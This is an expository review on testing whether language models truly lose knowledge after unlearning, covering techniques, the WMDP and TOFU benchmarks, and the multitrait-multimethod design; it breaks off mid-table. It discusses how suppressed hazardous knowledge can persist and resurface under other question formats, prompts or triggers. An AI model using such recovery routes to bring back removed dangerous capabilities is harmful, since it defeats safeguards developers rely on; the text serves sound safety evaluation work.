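# Testing whether a language model has truly lost a capability across question formats, languages and probes

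## What does it mean for a language model to lose a capability?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge or abilities. It grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked whether a developer could honour such a request without scrapping the whole model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* how the aim widened with generative models, as developers also came to want certain content kept out of a model's output, such as a copyrighted character or advice on making a toxin.

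A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. What it can recall is stored in billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can find a fact there and delete it like a row in a database. Developers therefore usually test whether a model has lost some knowledge by asking it questions and counting the right answers.

A model that fails a question about a fact may still produce that fact in another format. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the example of Stephen King's birth in 1947. A developer might train a model on question-and-answer pairs until it fails the question "When was Stephen King born?". The same model may still fill in the year in a sentence with a blank, or choose 1947 from a multiple-choice list. In the multiple-choice version, the model only has to output a letter such as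 "A", and nothing in the training made that letter less likely. One correct letter is weak evidence that the model still has the fact, since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, but a correct year in the blank is hard to get by luck. Ye and colleagues found such differences between formats with every established technique they tried.

### Capability and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965, linguists and psychologists have distinguished what someone is able to do from what they do on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of this because the wording of the question confuses her. Similarly, a model that cannot produce an answer in the required format may still give the correct continuation a higher probability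 than the incorrect one. A capability is what a model can do or recall under suitable conditions, and performance is its score on one test.

That definition depends heavily on what counts as "suitable conditions". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability more formally as present if the model's average score across a range of queries and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so under small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if only further training can supply it. This helps, but the result depends heavily on which prompts are included in the average. The King model counts as having lost the birth year if the prompts are all direct questions, but not if they also include fill-in-the-blank sentences. It is also unclear whether turning a question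 into a multiple-choice item counts as a small change.

Researchers often skip the distinction altogether and, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) complains, report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. When the aim is removal, the habit turns a low score into a claim of absence. At least three different states can produce that low score:

- The knowledge is absent. Nothing in the parameters would yield 1947, however anyone asked.
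- The knowledge is present but unexpressed. The parameters still hold the year, but this format does not bring it out.
- The model refuses. It outputs something like "I don't know", and the refusal leaves open whether the year is still there.

A marker who compares free answers with the answer key gives zero in all three cases.

Researchers disagree about when a capability counts as lost. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls a capability concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it without any change to the parameters, and erased if none does. Under this criterion, knowledge can count as erased even if light further training partly restores it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) is stricter and requires that the information be unrecoverable both from the outputs and from the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes between input and output. A survey, *LLM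 Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), uses a scale that runs from behavioural suppression through weakened internal representations to true removal, and places most gradient-based techniques at the lowest level. A technique such as negative preference optimisation can therefore count as erasure under the prompting criterion and as suppression on the survey's scale, without any disagreement about a measurement. Much of the dispute is resolved once a tester specifies whether an investigator may prompt the model, read its internal states or train it further.

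### How the main techniques work

An unlearning technique starts from a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually also a retain set, the material it should keep. Many techniques minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for forgetting and one for staying useful (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*). The model before treatment is the base model and the result is the unlearned model. The best comparison for the unlearned model is a never-trained model, one whose training left out the forget set from the start. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the retain model. Without a never-trained model, a tester can only guess how a model that never learned the material would score.

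*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to make the text in the forget set less probable rather than more. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and the model can end up producing gibberish.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) changes the model less as unlearning proceeds. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the base model gave it. NPO minimises (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. At the start, r equals 1. As r falls towards zero, so does the loss, and the updates to the model shrink.

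Both techniques are meant to remove a capability, but they work by lowering the probability of particular strings of words. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that this equates forgetting certain tokens with removing the knowledge behind them. The objective also doesn't specify which outputs should become more likely instead, which they think explains why models often produce nonsense and invented answers afterward.

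*Refusal training* fine-tunes the model on forget-set questions paired with answers such as "I cannot provide information on that". *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the objective as minimising −log p(r | q), where q is the question and r now stands for the refusal. The target is the refused state, and no term in the formula rewards a loss of knowledge. A variant, direct preference optimisation, pairs a refusal with the original answer and trains the model to favour the refusal.

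*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) trains the model to push its hidden states at a chosen layer towards a scaled random vector when it reads forget-set text. Later layers then receive noise instead of information. On retain-set text, training keeps the hidden states close to those of the base model. RMU is meant to remove the capability, but training only has to disrupt it.

*Circuit breaking* also acts on hidden states, usually at several layers. The version in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trains small add-on matrices to make the activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original ones, while keeping activations on harmless text unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues describe the goal as erasing all linearly encoded information about the harmful text. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* nevertheless classes circuit breaking as concealment, which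 would mean that the model still has the knowledge but doesn't express it.

*Filtering of training data* removes material before a model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues searched a training corpus for terms linked to dangerous biology and, under their stricter filter, dropped every document with two or more of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. The aim is for the capability to be literally absent because the model was never trained on the relevant material, rather than trained on it and then made to unlearn it. Although the filtered models had not stored the facts, they could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Anyone who claims that a capability is gone therefore has to specify whether they mean recalling facts or understanding a passage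 that contains them.

### WMDP and TOFU

Later research repeatedly uses two test collections from early 2024. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (4,157 in one version of the paper, though the total varies). The questions cover precursors and components of hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

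Li and colleagues applied an early form of RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They counted whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer. This method always produces a letter, so it cannot detect a refusal.

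O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that had never seen the hazardous material, but had learned ordinary test-taking shortcuts, could therefore score well above the 25% floor. A score of 29.3% may then be lower than ignorance alone would produce, and may mean that the technique disturbed how the model handles such questions as well as what it recalls. O'Brien and colleagues responded to the problem of shortcuts by cutting the biology test to 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could all guess from the options alone.

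For the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (*TOFU*), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 200 authors, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the invented authors do not exist, the models could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* described TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

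TOFU's answers are free text, so it has no fixed chance level. One of its scores, ROUGE-L recall, measures how much of the reference answer reappears, in order, in the model's answer. Before training on the invented authors, Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44; after training, they scored 0.98 and 0.87. A model can get part of this score without knowing the answer. For example, one reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and a model that ended the same sentence with "Romance" would match eight of the ten words.

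Maini and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model with one fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept, which never saw the forget set. For each forget-set question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, adjusting for length. They then check whether these ratios differ between the two models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference. With two authors to forget (forty questions), none of the four techniques they tried got above 0.05. Some did on larger forget sets, but by then the models had become close to useless for anything else. A high p-value only means that the test found no difference. Forty questions give the test little power to find one, yet it did so for all four techniques.

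Maini and colleagues also raise the problem of abstention. If a model always declines to discuss a person, it is hard to tell whether it still has the information. Their ratio partly addresses this because it is calculated from the probabilities of right and wrong answers, even when the model would output neither.

TOFU makes it easy to train a comparison model that never saw the tested facts, but knowledge from a brief fine-tuning may not be stored in the same way as facts learned from years of web text. WMDP tests knowledge that models acquired in ordinary training, but for a model like Zephyr-7B there is no otherwise identical model trained without the biology. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues provide this comparison, but only for their own architecture. The scores above come from small 2023 models and are now mostly of historical interest, though the two benchmark designs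 remain relevant.

### Exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning

Feng and colleagues distinguish three goals that share the name of unlearning, and "gone" means something different under each.

Exact unlearning requires a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone, and the simplest way to get one is to retrain from scratch. Here "gone" means that the forget set had no influence on the model's parameters. This is a claim about the model's history, so the training procedure can establish it but no set of questions could. Exact unlearning also guarantees little about the model's output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes a phone number from the training data. The retrained model has still learned what phone numbers look like and may generate that same number. They add that retraining can only leave out identifiable items. "How to synthesise a toxic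 molecule" is not an item in a dataset, so someone has to decide which documents contain that knowledge.

Approximate unlearning requires the unlearned model to be statistically close, rather than equivalent, to one retrained without the data, using a definition similar to differential privacy. A typical condition has two small constants, ε and δ. For any set S of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in S is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same holds with the two swapped. Under this definition, "gone" means that the remaining influence of the data has a proven bound. Bogen and colleagues caution that nearly all such proofs concern classifiers and similar models, and do not carry over directly to generative ones. TOFU's statistical test makes a similar comparison using one kind of score computed from the models' outputs,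 but it does not prove a bound.

Heuristic unlearning aims for a model that does not produce the unwanted content, without using a retrained model as the reference. RMU, refusal training and circuit breaking are heuristic methods. In practice, gradient ascent and NPO are too when applied to large language models, because there is no proof that the result is close to a retrained model. Usage varies, and Feng and colleagues count some fine-tuning of this sort as approximate unlearning. Under the heuristic definition, "gone" means that the content did not appear in the tests that were run, so the choice of tests matters much more than in the other two cases.

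A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. The retrained model that reproduces the phone number fully meets the exact standard but still outputs what its developer wanted to keep out. A model that refuses every question about Stephen King may pass a heuristic test even though the text from which it learned his birth year still affects its parameters.

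## How does a multitrait-multimethod design separate lost ability from an effect of the test?

Separating lost knowledge from an effect of the test requires testing several topics, each in several formats. Suppose a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology falls to chance after unlearning. The model may have lost the knowledge, or the unlearning technique may have disrupted how it picks a letter. In the second case, its multiple-choice scores in history would also fall, while its free answers about biology would stay about as good as before. Testing only biology in two formats cannot rule out general damage to the model. If the test instead covers two topics in a single format, it remains possible that the model could still answer biology questions in another format.

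Psychologists had the same problem when testing people, and Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out what became the standard design for addressing it in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They call whatever a test is supposed to measure a trait, and a way of measuring it a method. Every test combines a trait with a method, so people's scores can differ because of either.

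In one of their examples, from a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst were both measured with an activity wheel and correlated at 0.87. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Each measure correlated about as highly with itself on retesting, at 0.83 and 0.92. Hunger and thirst probably correlated so highly because some rats run more than others, but someone who saw only the wheel data might conclude that they were a single drive. Differences in scores that come from the way of measuring are called method variance.

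### The matrix and its four criteria

To build the matrix, a researcher measures every trait by every method in the same group of people, then correlates each set of scores with every other. Campbell and Fiske reprint a small matrix in which the traits are knowledge of mechanical facts and knowledge of electrical facts, and the methods are verbal and pictorial questions.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
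|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which measure how consistent a test's scores are, for example between its two halves or across two sittings. The top left and bottom right corners are the monomethod blocks, where both tests use the same kind of question. The bottom left corner is the heteromethod block, where one test is verbal and the other pictorial. The validity diagonal of that block, 0.61 and 0.51, gives the correlations between tests of the same topic by different methods. The other two numbers in the block, 0.49 and 0.45, are correlations between tests that differ in both topic and method.

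Campbell and Fiske judge such a matrix by four criteria:

1. The values on the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should be higher than the other values in its row and column of the heteromethod block, where the tests share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
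4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researcher uses.

The first criterion is met when different methods give similar results for the same trait, which is convergent evidence. The other three concern discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure is specific to its trait.

The mechanical and electrical tests easily meet the first criterion. They also meet the second, though for electrical facts the margin is only 0.51 against 0.49. They fail the third, because 0.61 and 0.51 are both below 0.63 and 0.64. People's pictorial scores on mechanical facts correlate slightly more strongly with their pictorial scores on electrical facts than with their verbal scores on the same mechanical facts. The fourth criterion needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them, which leaves no pattern to compare.

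The measures in the data that Campbell and Fiske collected normally failed the third criterion. Published tests often failed even the second, which looks too easy to be worth checking. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1936 analysis of a test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. The parts generally correlated more strongly with tests of ordinary mental alertness that used different tasks.

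Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, where reliability is agreement between the most similar methods and validity is agreement between the most different. Agreement between a multiple-choice question and a reworded version of it is close to the reliability end. A multiple-choice question and a free answer differ more, and a free answer and a probe, which reads a model's internal states without asking it anything, differ even more.

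### Splitting a score into trait, method and error

Later researchers wrote the same idea as a statistical model. The score X for topic t in format f has three parts:

X = λ·T + γ·M + e

T is the person's level on the topic, M is how well that person copes with the format, and e is random error. The weights λ and γ say how strongly each affects the score. To see where the criteria come from, put everything on a standard scale, let T and M be independent, and give all tests the same weights. Write φ for the correlation between the two topics and ψ for the correlation between the two formats. The model then implies three kinds of correlation:

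- same topic, different formats: λ² + γ²ψ
- different topics, same format: λ²φ + γ²
- different topics, different formats: λ²φ + γ²ψ

Subtracting the last line from the first leaves λ²(1 − φ), the variance specific to one topic. Subtracting it from the second leaves γ²(1 − ψ), the variance specific to one format. In the table above, the three averages are 0.56, 0.635 and 0.47, so the topic accounts for 0.09 and the format for 0.165, almost twice as much. Dividing 0.09, 0.165 and 0.47 by the average reliability of 0.77 gives their shares of the non-random variance, which are about 12% for topic, 21% for format and 61% for whatever all four tests have in common. The psychologist Philip Vernon had reached nearly the same shares by an approximate technique.

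Campbell and Fiske point out that the 61% could be real knowledge, such as general experience in a workshop. It could equally be an effect of the multiple-choice method that both formats share, or a difference in motivation or test-taking skill. The 21% is therefore a minimum. Similarly, when a tester compares two formats that both ask a language model direct questions in English, anything that affects such questions in general will look like a property of the model's knowledge.

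In principle, a researcher with enough traits and methods can estimate all the weights and correlations at once, without assuming that any are equal. Two of each give only six correlations for ten unknowns, which is too few. Three of each give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is enough on paper. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the full model often fails in practice. The estimation may never settle on an answer, or it may produce negative variances, which cannot exist. This happens even with simulated data built to fit the model. Researchers have tried forcing the methods to be uncorrelated, dropping one method factor, or moving method effects into the error terms, but experts still don't agree on which version to use.

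Marsh and colleagues go back to the 1959 criteria instead. They first correct the correlations for measurement error and then test each comparison for statistical significance. They demonstrate this with data from 18,047 school students. Someone studying unlearning may have only ten models, so the simple comparisons are the part of this tradition most likely to be usable.

### Topics as traits and formats as methods

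In an unlearning experiment, topics can serve as the traits and question formats as the methods. At least three topics are useful: the forget topic, such as the virology behind a biological weapon; a closely related topic that the model should keep, such as textbook microbiology; and an unrelated topic, such as European history. If the microbiology scores fall too, the technique has removed more than intended. If the history scores fall as well, either the model has suffered general damage or the test has stopped working.

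Campbell and Fiske warn that a researcher can only show that a trait differs from the other traits in the matrix, not that it differs from all others, so it matters whether the matrix includes a near neighbour. In their example, social poise is easy to tell apart from an interest in art and harder to tell apart from leadership. Similarly, showing that a model kept its knowledge of history is an easier test than showing that it kept a capability close to the one removed.

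The formats might be multiple choice by letter, cloze scoring (which compares the probability of each answer as text, without showing the model a list), free answers and a probe. Every topic should appear in every format. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cites this requirement as one reason social scientists have seldom used the full design. It is easier to meet with language models, which can answer thousands of questions without tiring, although someone still has to check that each question tests the same fact after it is converted to another format.

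Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the purpose of the test. A model's habit of refusing questions is method variance if a tester wants to know whether it still has its knowledge of virology, but may be the trait to measure if a developer wants to know whether it behaves safely. Marsh and colleagues show that this choice can reverse the conclusion. In their data, students' confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with their confidence in physics, and at 0.35 with their extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of 0.16 is evidence for treating "confidence" as a distinct trait, and equally strong evidence against treating "mathematics" as one. A tester should therefore decide whether refusal is trait or method before looking at the scores.

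Disagreement between measures also has to be interpreted differently in unlearning than in personality testing. Campbell and Fiske list several possible explanations when two personality measures disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. With factual recall, one format is often enough to show that a model still has the knowledge. If a model reliably writes out the correct synthesis route in free answers, and the prompt did not supply it, the model knows the route even if it does badly on multiple choice. Averaging the two scores would hide that the knowledge remains.

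### What do the correlations run over?

In psychology, each correlation in the matrix is computed across people. One unlearned model gives only one score for each combination of topic and format, and a correlation can't be computed from a single pair of scores. A tester who wants the full matrix has to vary something other than people.

The closest equivalent to a group of people is a group of models, but testers rarely have many. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave personality-style questions to 25 models, 30 times each. Repeated runs of the same model are not independent, so Contreras weighted the 258,097 responses to count each model once, which gave an effective sample of 25. At that size, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, which is far too wide to show whether it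 is higher than a correlation of 0.45. Models also differ in overall strength. A larger model tends to score higher on both virology and history, which raises every correlation in the matrix and makes the second and third criteria harder to meet.

Another option is to save a model at many points during unlearning and correlate the scores of these checkpoints. This takes little compute and can show whether scores on two formats decline together. But even fifty checkpoints from one run are not independent samples. If the technique gradually damages every ability, all the scores will fall together and every correlation will be close to 1.

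Questions can also serve as the cases. The tester asks about the same 500 facts in two formats and checks whether the model misses the same ones in both. This works with a single model, but it fills in only the validity diagonal. A virology fact doesn't pair naturally with any particular history fact, so the tester can't correlate the two topics or make the comparisons that provide discriminant evidence.

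### The floor problem

Even with plenty of models, correlations have a more basic weakness here. They depend on differences between cases, and successful unlearning removes the differences.

Suppose a group of base models averages 60% on a test of 100 four-option questions, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. Having only 100 questions adds chance variance of about 24. The reliability is then 100/124, or 0.81. Two formats that measured exactly the same knowledge equally well would correlate at about 0.81.

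If unlearning works on all of these models, they guess, average about 25%, and differ in true accuracy by perhaps 1 point. The true variance is then 1 and the chance variance about 19, so the reliability and the expected correlation between the formats both drop to 0.05. In free answers, a model without the knowledge may get nothing right, and if every model scores zero, the correlation cannot be calculated.

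A tester who applied the first criterion to these unlearned models would find no convergent evidence and might conclude that the formats measure different things, even though both correctly show that nothing is left. Campbell and Fiske recognized that restricting the range of a trait lowers its reliabilities and correlations, and they considered this most dangerous when it affects some traits more than others. Unlearning does this on purpose by restricting the range on the forget topic and leaving other topics alone.

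Mixing base and unlearned models restores the spread in scores, but the correlation then mostly reflects the gap between the two groups. Comparing the groups directly is simpler.

That suggests doing the work in two stages. First, the tester validates the formats on models that have the ability at different levels, checking that scores for the same topic correlate across formats more strongly than they correlate with scores for other topics. If cloze and free-answer scores for virology do not agree in models that know virology, their later agreement in an unlearned model is weak evidence. It also helps to include never-trained models, to see what score each format gives when the knowledge is missing. In the second stage, the tester measures how far each score falls after unlearning, rather than how the scores correlate.

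### Comparing the fall across topics and formats

The comparison has three dimensions: before or after unlearning, topic, and format. For each topic t and format f, the fall is

D(t, f) = score before − score after

and the specific fall for a format is

S(f) = D(forget topic, f) − D(unrelated topic, f)

The same calculation, with the near neighbour in place of the unrelated topic, shows how precise the removal was. If the technique has removed the forget topic and little else, S is large and about the same size in every format.

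Each subtraction removes a different unwanted effect. Some formats are easier than others, both before and after unlearning, and this constant difference cancels in D. A technique may also change how the model handles a format, for example by making it choose "A" most of the time. That lowers scores on all topics, so it stays in D but largely cancels in S. A format effect that occurs only on the forget topic, such as a trained refusal of direct questions about viruses, remains after both subtractions and appears as a difference in S between formats.

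One complication is that formats have different amounts of room to fall. A multiple-choice score can drop from 65% to about 25%, and a free-answer score from 40% to zero. Both models have then lost everything, and the raw falls happen to match at 40 points, but a free-answer score that started at 20% could only fall by 20. A fairer unit is the share of the possible fall:

share lost = (before − after) / (before − floor)

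The floor is the score of a never-trained model or, if there isn't one, the chance score.

In the RMU results on Zephyr-7B from the previous section, the biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. With a floor of 25%, that is a loss of 36.2 points out of a possible 40.5, or 89%, compared with about 4% on MMLU. The fall specific to biology is large, but the results cover only one question format, so they compare abilities but not test methods. The floor is also uncertain. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and with that as the floor, the share lost would be 186%, which is impossible for a loss of knowledge.

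The invented figures below show how five different outcomes would appear. Each cell gives the percentage lost in multiple choice, then in free answers.

| Outcome | Forget topic | Near neighbour | Unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget topic removed | 95 / 93 | 10 / 8 | 2 / 3 |
| Forget topic suppressed in one format | 95 / 15 | 8 / 4 | 2 / 1 |
| Multiple-choice answering disturbed | 95 / 5 | 90 / 4 | 92 / 3 |
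| Neighbouring knowledge lost as well | 95 / 93 | 70 / 68 | 3 / 2 |
| General damage | 95 / 93 | 88 / 90 | 85 / 89 |

The multiple-choice score on the forget topic is the same in all five rows, so that score alone could not distinguish them. Adding multiple-choice questions on the unrelated topic would reveal the disturbed answering and the general damage. Free-answer questions would be needed to reveal the suppression, and questions on the near neighbour to reveal the over-broad removal.

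A model that refuses virology questions in both formats would also produce the numbers in the top row. As with the 61% in the mechanical and electrical tests, an effect common to every format in the comparison looks like a property of the trait, and only a format that differs more from the others can reveal it. Treating equal shares lost in two formats as equal losses of knowledge is also an assumption. A later section discusses this question of measurement invariance.

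The comparison needs a lot of questions. With 100 in each cell and accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 points. Comparing the specific falls of two formats involves eight scores, so if the scores are independent, the standard error of the comparison is about 14 points. With 1,000 questions in each cell it is about 4.5 points, and using the same facts throughout usually reduces it further. A small test would probably find no significant difference even if the falls differed a lot, so that result is not enough to show that they are similar. The tester should state beforehand how large a gap would count as different, say 10 points, and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10 points.

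Asking more questions makes the result more certain only for the model tested. To find out whether the unlearning technique would have the same effect on another model, or even on the same model with a different random seed, the tester has to repeat the whole comparison on several unlearned models.

### Uses of the design on language models

So far, researchers have applied the matrix to language models mainly in studies of personality. In an early example, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave each model two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 statements, that both measure the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion. To get variation within a single model, they combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, then computed the correlations across these 1,250 combinations.

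In the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and (in a later revision of the study) GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, about 0.5 higher than the correlations between different traits. In base versions of Llama 2, which were not trained to follow instructions, the average correlation for the same trait was practically zero. Another base model, PaLM 62B, answered inconsistently even within one questionnaire, leaving little stable variation to correlate with a second. The near-zero correlation in Llama 2 therefore does not show that the models had a personality which the two questionnaires measured differently. As with the floor problem, a correlation near zero is uninformative until the tester knows that the scores are reliable.

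The figure of 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both questionnaires ask the model to rate statements about itself on a five-point scale. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between methods this similar is closer to reliability than to validity.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) chose methods that differ more in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and measured six personality facets in three ways: the persona's self-ratings, its choices between courses of action in 30 described situations, and its free answers, which another model scored. With four models and five ways of describing the personas, they had 360 tests of the validity diagonal, each using correlations across the 75 personas.

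The first criterion held in 99% of the tests, the second in 79% and the third in 71%. All three held in 68% of the tests, and in 75% and 63% on two other sets of personas drawn from real chats. Zhang and colleagues did not report the fourth. The methods therefore almost always agreed, but nearly a third of the tests failed on specificity. The failures were concentrated in certain facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, but creative imagination met the third criterion in only 18% of its tests. This is a reason to distrust an unlearning report that shows a drop on the forget topic in two formats but includes no comparison topics.

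Zhang and colleagues add that all three measures come from the same model, so they cannot rule out a shared response style. They treat the result as a check of internal consistency and do not claim that the persona resembles the real person.

Contreras found much worse agreement among the 25 models mentioned above. He tested the same behavioural tendencies in two formats, direct statements and short scenarios, and the two ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. His final questionnaire had internal reliabilities of at least 0.93, yet the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 on average with human raters' judgements of their actual answers. Those judgements correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges, so the raters were not just guessing. High reliability within one format is therefore very weak evidence that results will hold in another.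 However, his traits are tendencies such as caution and wordiness, and factual knowledge may well carry over between formats better than self-description does.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a more general version. They would represent each answer as a point in a space where answers with similar meanings lie close together. Changing the method, for instance by paraphrasing or translating the question, moves the point. They treat this movement as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, as in the older factor model. One of their measures divides the average distance between a model's answers in different languages by the distance that paraphrasing alone produces in one language. A value near 1 would mean that translation moves the answers no more than paraphrasing does.

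Sakhawat and colleagues did not test their proposal on data. They note that the results would depend on the quality of the model that converts text into points, and that filling in the whole matrix would be expensive. They also exclude formal logic, arithmetic and computer code, where changing one character can make a correct answer wrong. The design also does not fully separate traits from methods, because one of its three traits is instability under changes of method, which Campbell and Fiske would have called method variance.

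Tests of forgotten facts probably have to exclude more than code and arithmetic. If a model gives Stephen King's year of birth as 1974 instead of 1947, the two answers would lie close together in such a space, so the loss of the fact would appear as a small movement.

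## Does forgetting hold when the same fact is asked in another form?

In most published tests, forgetting only partly carries over to other forms of the question. A technique usually lowers scores most on the kind of question the developer used in training. But some of the reported gaps shrink once the tester subtracts the loss on retained facts and allows for guessing, and very few of these tests include a model that was never trained on the facts.

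### The ORT benchmark

Ye and colleagues use the term "form-dependent bias" for forgetting that depends on wording and task, and they built a benchmark called ORT to measure it. ORT has a forget set and a retain set, covers 200 well-known people, and tests facts about them in four formats: a direct question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice item, and a task in which the model spells out the answer. Ye and colleagues applied existing unlearning techniques to Llama 3 and Mistral, two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

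On Llama 3, refusal training cut the probability of the correct answer to direct questions by 58.12% for facts in the forget set and by 48.11% for facts the model was supposed to keep. Only about 10 points of the fall were therefore specific to the forget set, apparently because the model had learned to refuse questions about people in general. With gradient ascent, the specific fall was about 34 points on direct questions but only about 10 on spelled-out answers. Those two figures should be closer together if a technique has removed the facts, although formats also differ in difficulty, so unequal falls don't necessarily mean unequal forgetting.

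In one result on Mistral, probability fell by 79.51% on the forget set and 71.56% on the retain set, a gap of about 8 points. This gap may be a slightly unfair measure, because two large percentage falls have little room to differ. Another way is to compare what remains. Mistral kept 20.49% of its original probability on the forget set and 28.44% on the retain set, so the forget facts ended up 28% lower relative to the retained ones. The same calculation gives 19% for refusal training on Llama 3. The two measures rank the cases in opposite orders, but in both cases the facts that the model should have kept fell by most of the amount that the forget facts did.

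Ye and colleagues attribute the differences between formats to two ways that training fails to transfer. Training on one task often has little effect on another, so a model that answers questions incorrectly may still fill in blanks correctly. Making the answer's tokens less likely in one format also does not directly affect the tokens that another format needs, as in the King example.

The same mechanism can hide damage to retained knowledge. If refusal training had ruined a model's free answers about everybody, multiple-choice questions on the retain set would hardly show it, because the model only has to produce a letter. A developer who measured forgetting with free answers and retention with multiple choice would report a specific fall of nearly 58 points for the Llama 3 model instead of 10.

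Their own technique, Rank-one Concept Redirection (ROCR), targets what the four formats have in common, which is the person they ask about. It edits the parameters directly, within seconds and without training, so that the model treats one concept as another, harmless one. The simplest edit of this kind changes a weight matrix W to

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where k is the vector that the person's name produces inside the model and v is the output wanted in its place. The new matrix turns k into v and leaves every input at right angles to k unchanged. Since the edit acts on the name and not on an answer, it should work whichever tokens the answer needs.

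On multiple-choice questions, ROCR lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 24.5%. The drop is small partly because a model that knew nothing could still guess. If the base model gave the correct letter on a four-option question a probability of 90%, complete ignorance would lower it to 25%, a relative fall of 72%. ROCR's 24.5% would be about a third of that fall, or about two-fifths if the base model had started at 60%. In both cases, the model would keep most of its advantage over guessing.

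### Questions that leave out the name

All four ORT formats ask about a named person, and an edit tied to the name may have no effect when a question omits it. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with other techniques in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. Their benchmark, SUITE, has 25 facts for each of four topics to forget, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" An indirect question asks the same thing about "the disaster of January 1986". A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"

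They first trained Llama-3.2-3B on direct questions alone, then on SUITE's wider training set, which adds reverse questions and more kinds of retain question. Neither set contained indirect questions. The table gives the percentage of Challenger facts that the model still revealed. "Gradient difference" combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Technique | Training | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
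|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 92 | 92 | 100 |
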